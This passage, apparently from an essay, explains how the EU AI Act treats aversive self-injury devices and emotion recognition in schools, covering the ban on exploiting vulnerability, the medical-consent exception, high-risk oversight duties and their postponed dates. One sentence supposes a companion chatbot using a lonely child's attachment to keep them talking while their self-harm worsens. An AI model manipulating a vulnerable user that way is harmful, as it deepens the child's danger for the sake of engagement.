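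When a correction has no proven benefit, as with the wristband, a person's refusal should be enough to stop it. Refusal cannot always decide the matter, because a child who pulls out an insulin tube still needs insulin.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

SIBIS would probably not count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, which defines such systems by their ability to infer outputs from inputs. SIBIS uses a steel ball to close a circuit, which involves no inference, and the GED relies on staff. The Act could apply to a modern device that used a trained model to predict self-injury and then acted on the prediction.

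Since 2 February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system seriously distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot might meet those conditions if it used a lonely child's attachment to keep them talking while their self-harm got worse, but a wristband that helps a pupil calm down would not.

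The Act's introductory text adds that this ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example treatment given with the explicit consent of the patient or a legal representative. An AI-controlled shock device might therefore escape the ban if a country's law and medical standards allowed it and a parent consented. The Act would then depend on the kind of consent that the FDA considers inadequate protection.

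The ban on inferring emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces took effect on the same date, with the narrow exemption for medical and safety uses described earlier. A system that qualifies for the exemption still counts as high-risk, because the Act puts all legal emotion recognition in that category.

The makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. These requirements are sensible, but they protect a child only if the overseer is willing to stop the system for the child's sake. At the Rotenberg Center, for example, trained people had complete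 control of every shock.

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A school that buys such a system before the duties apply could write the same duties into its contract.
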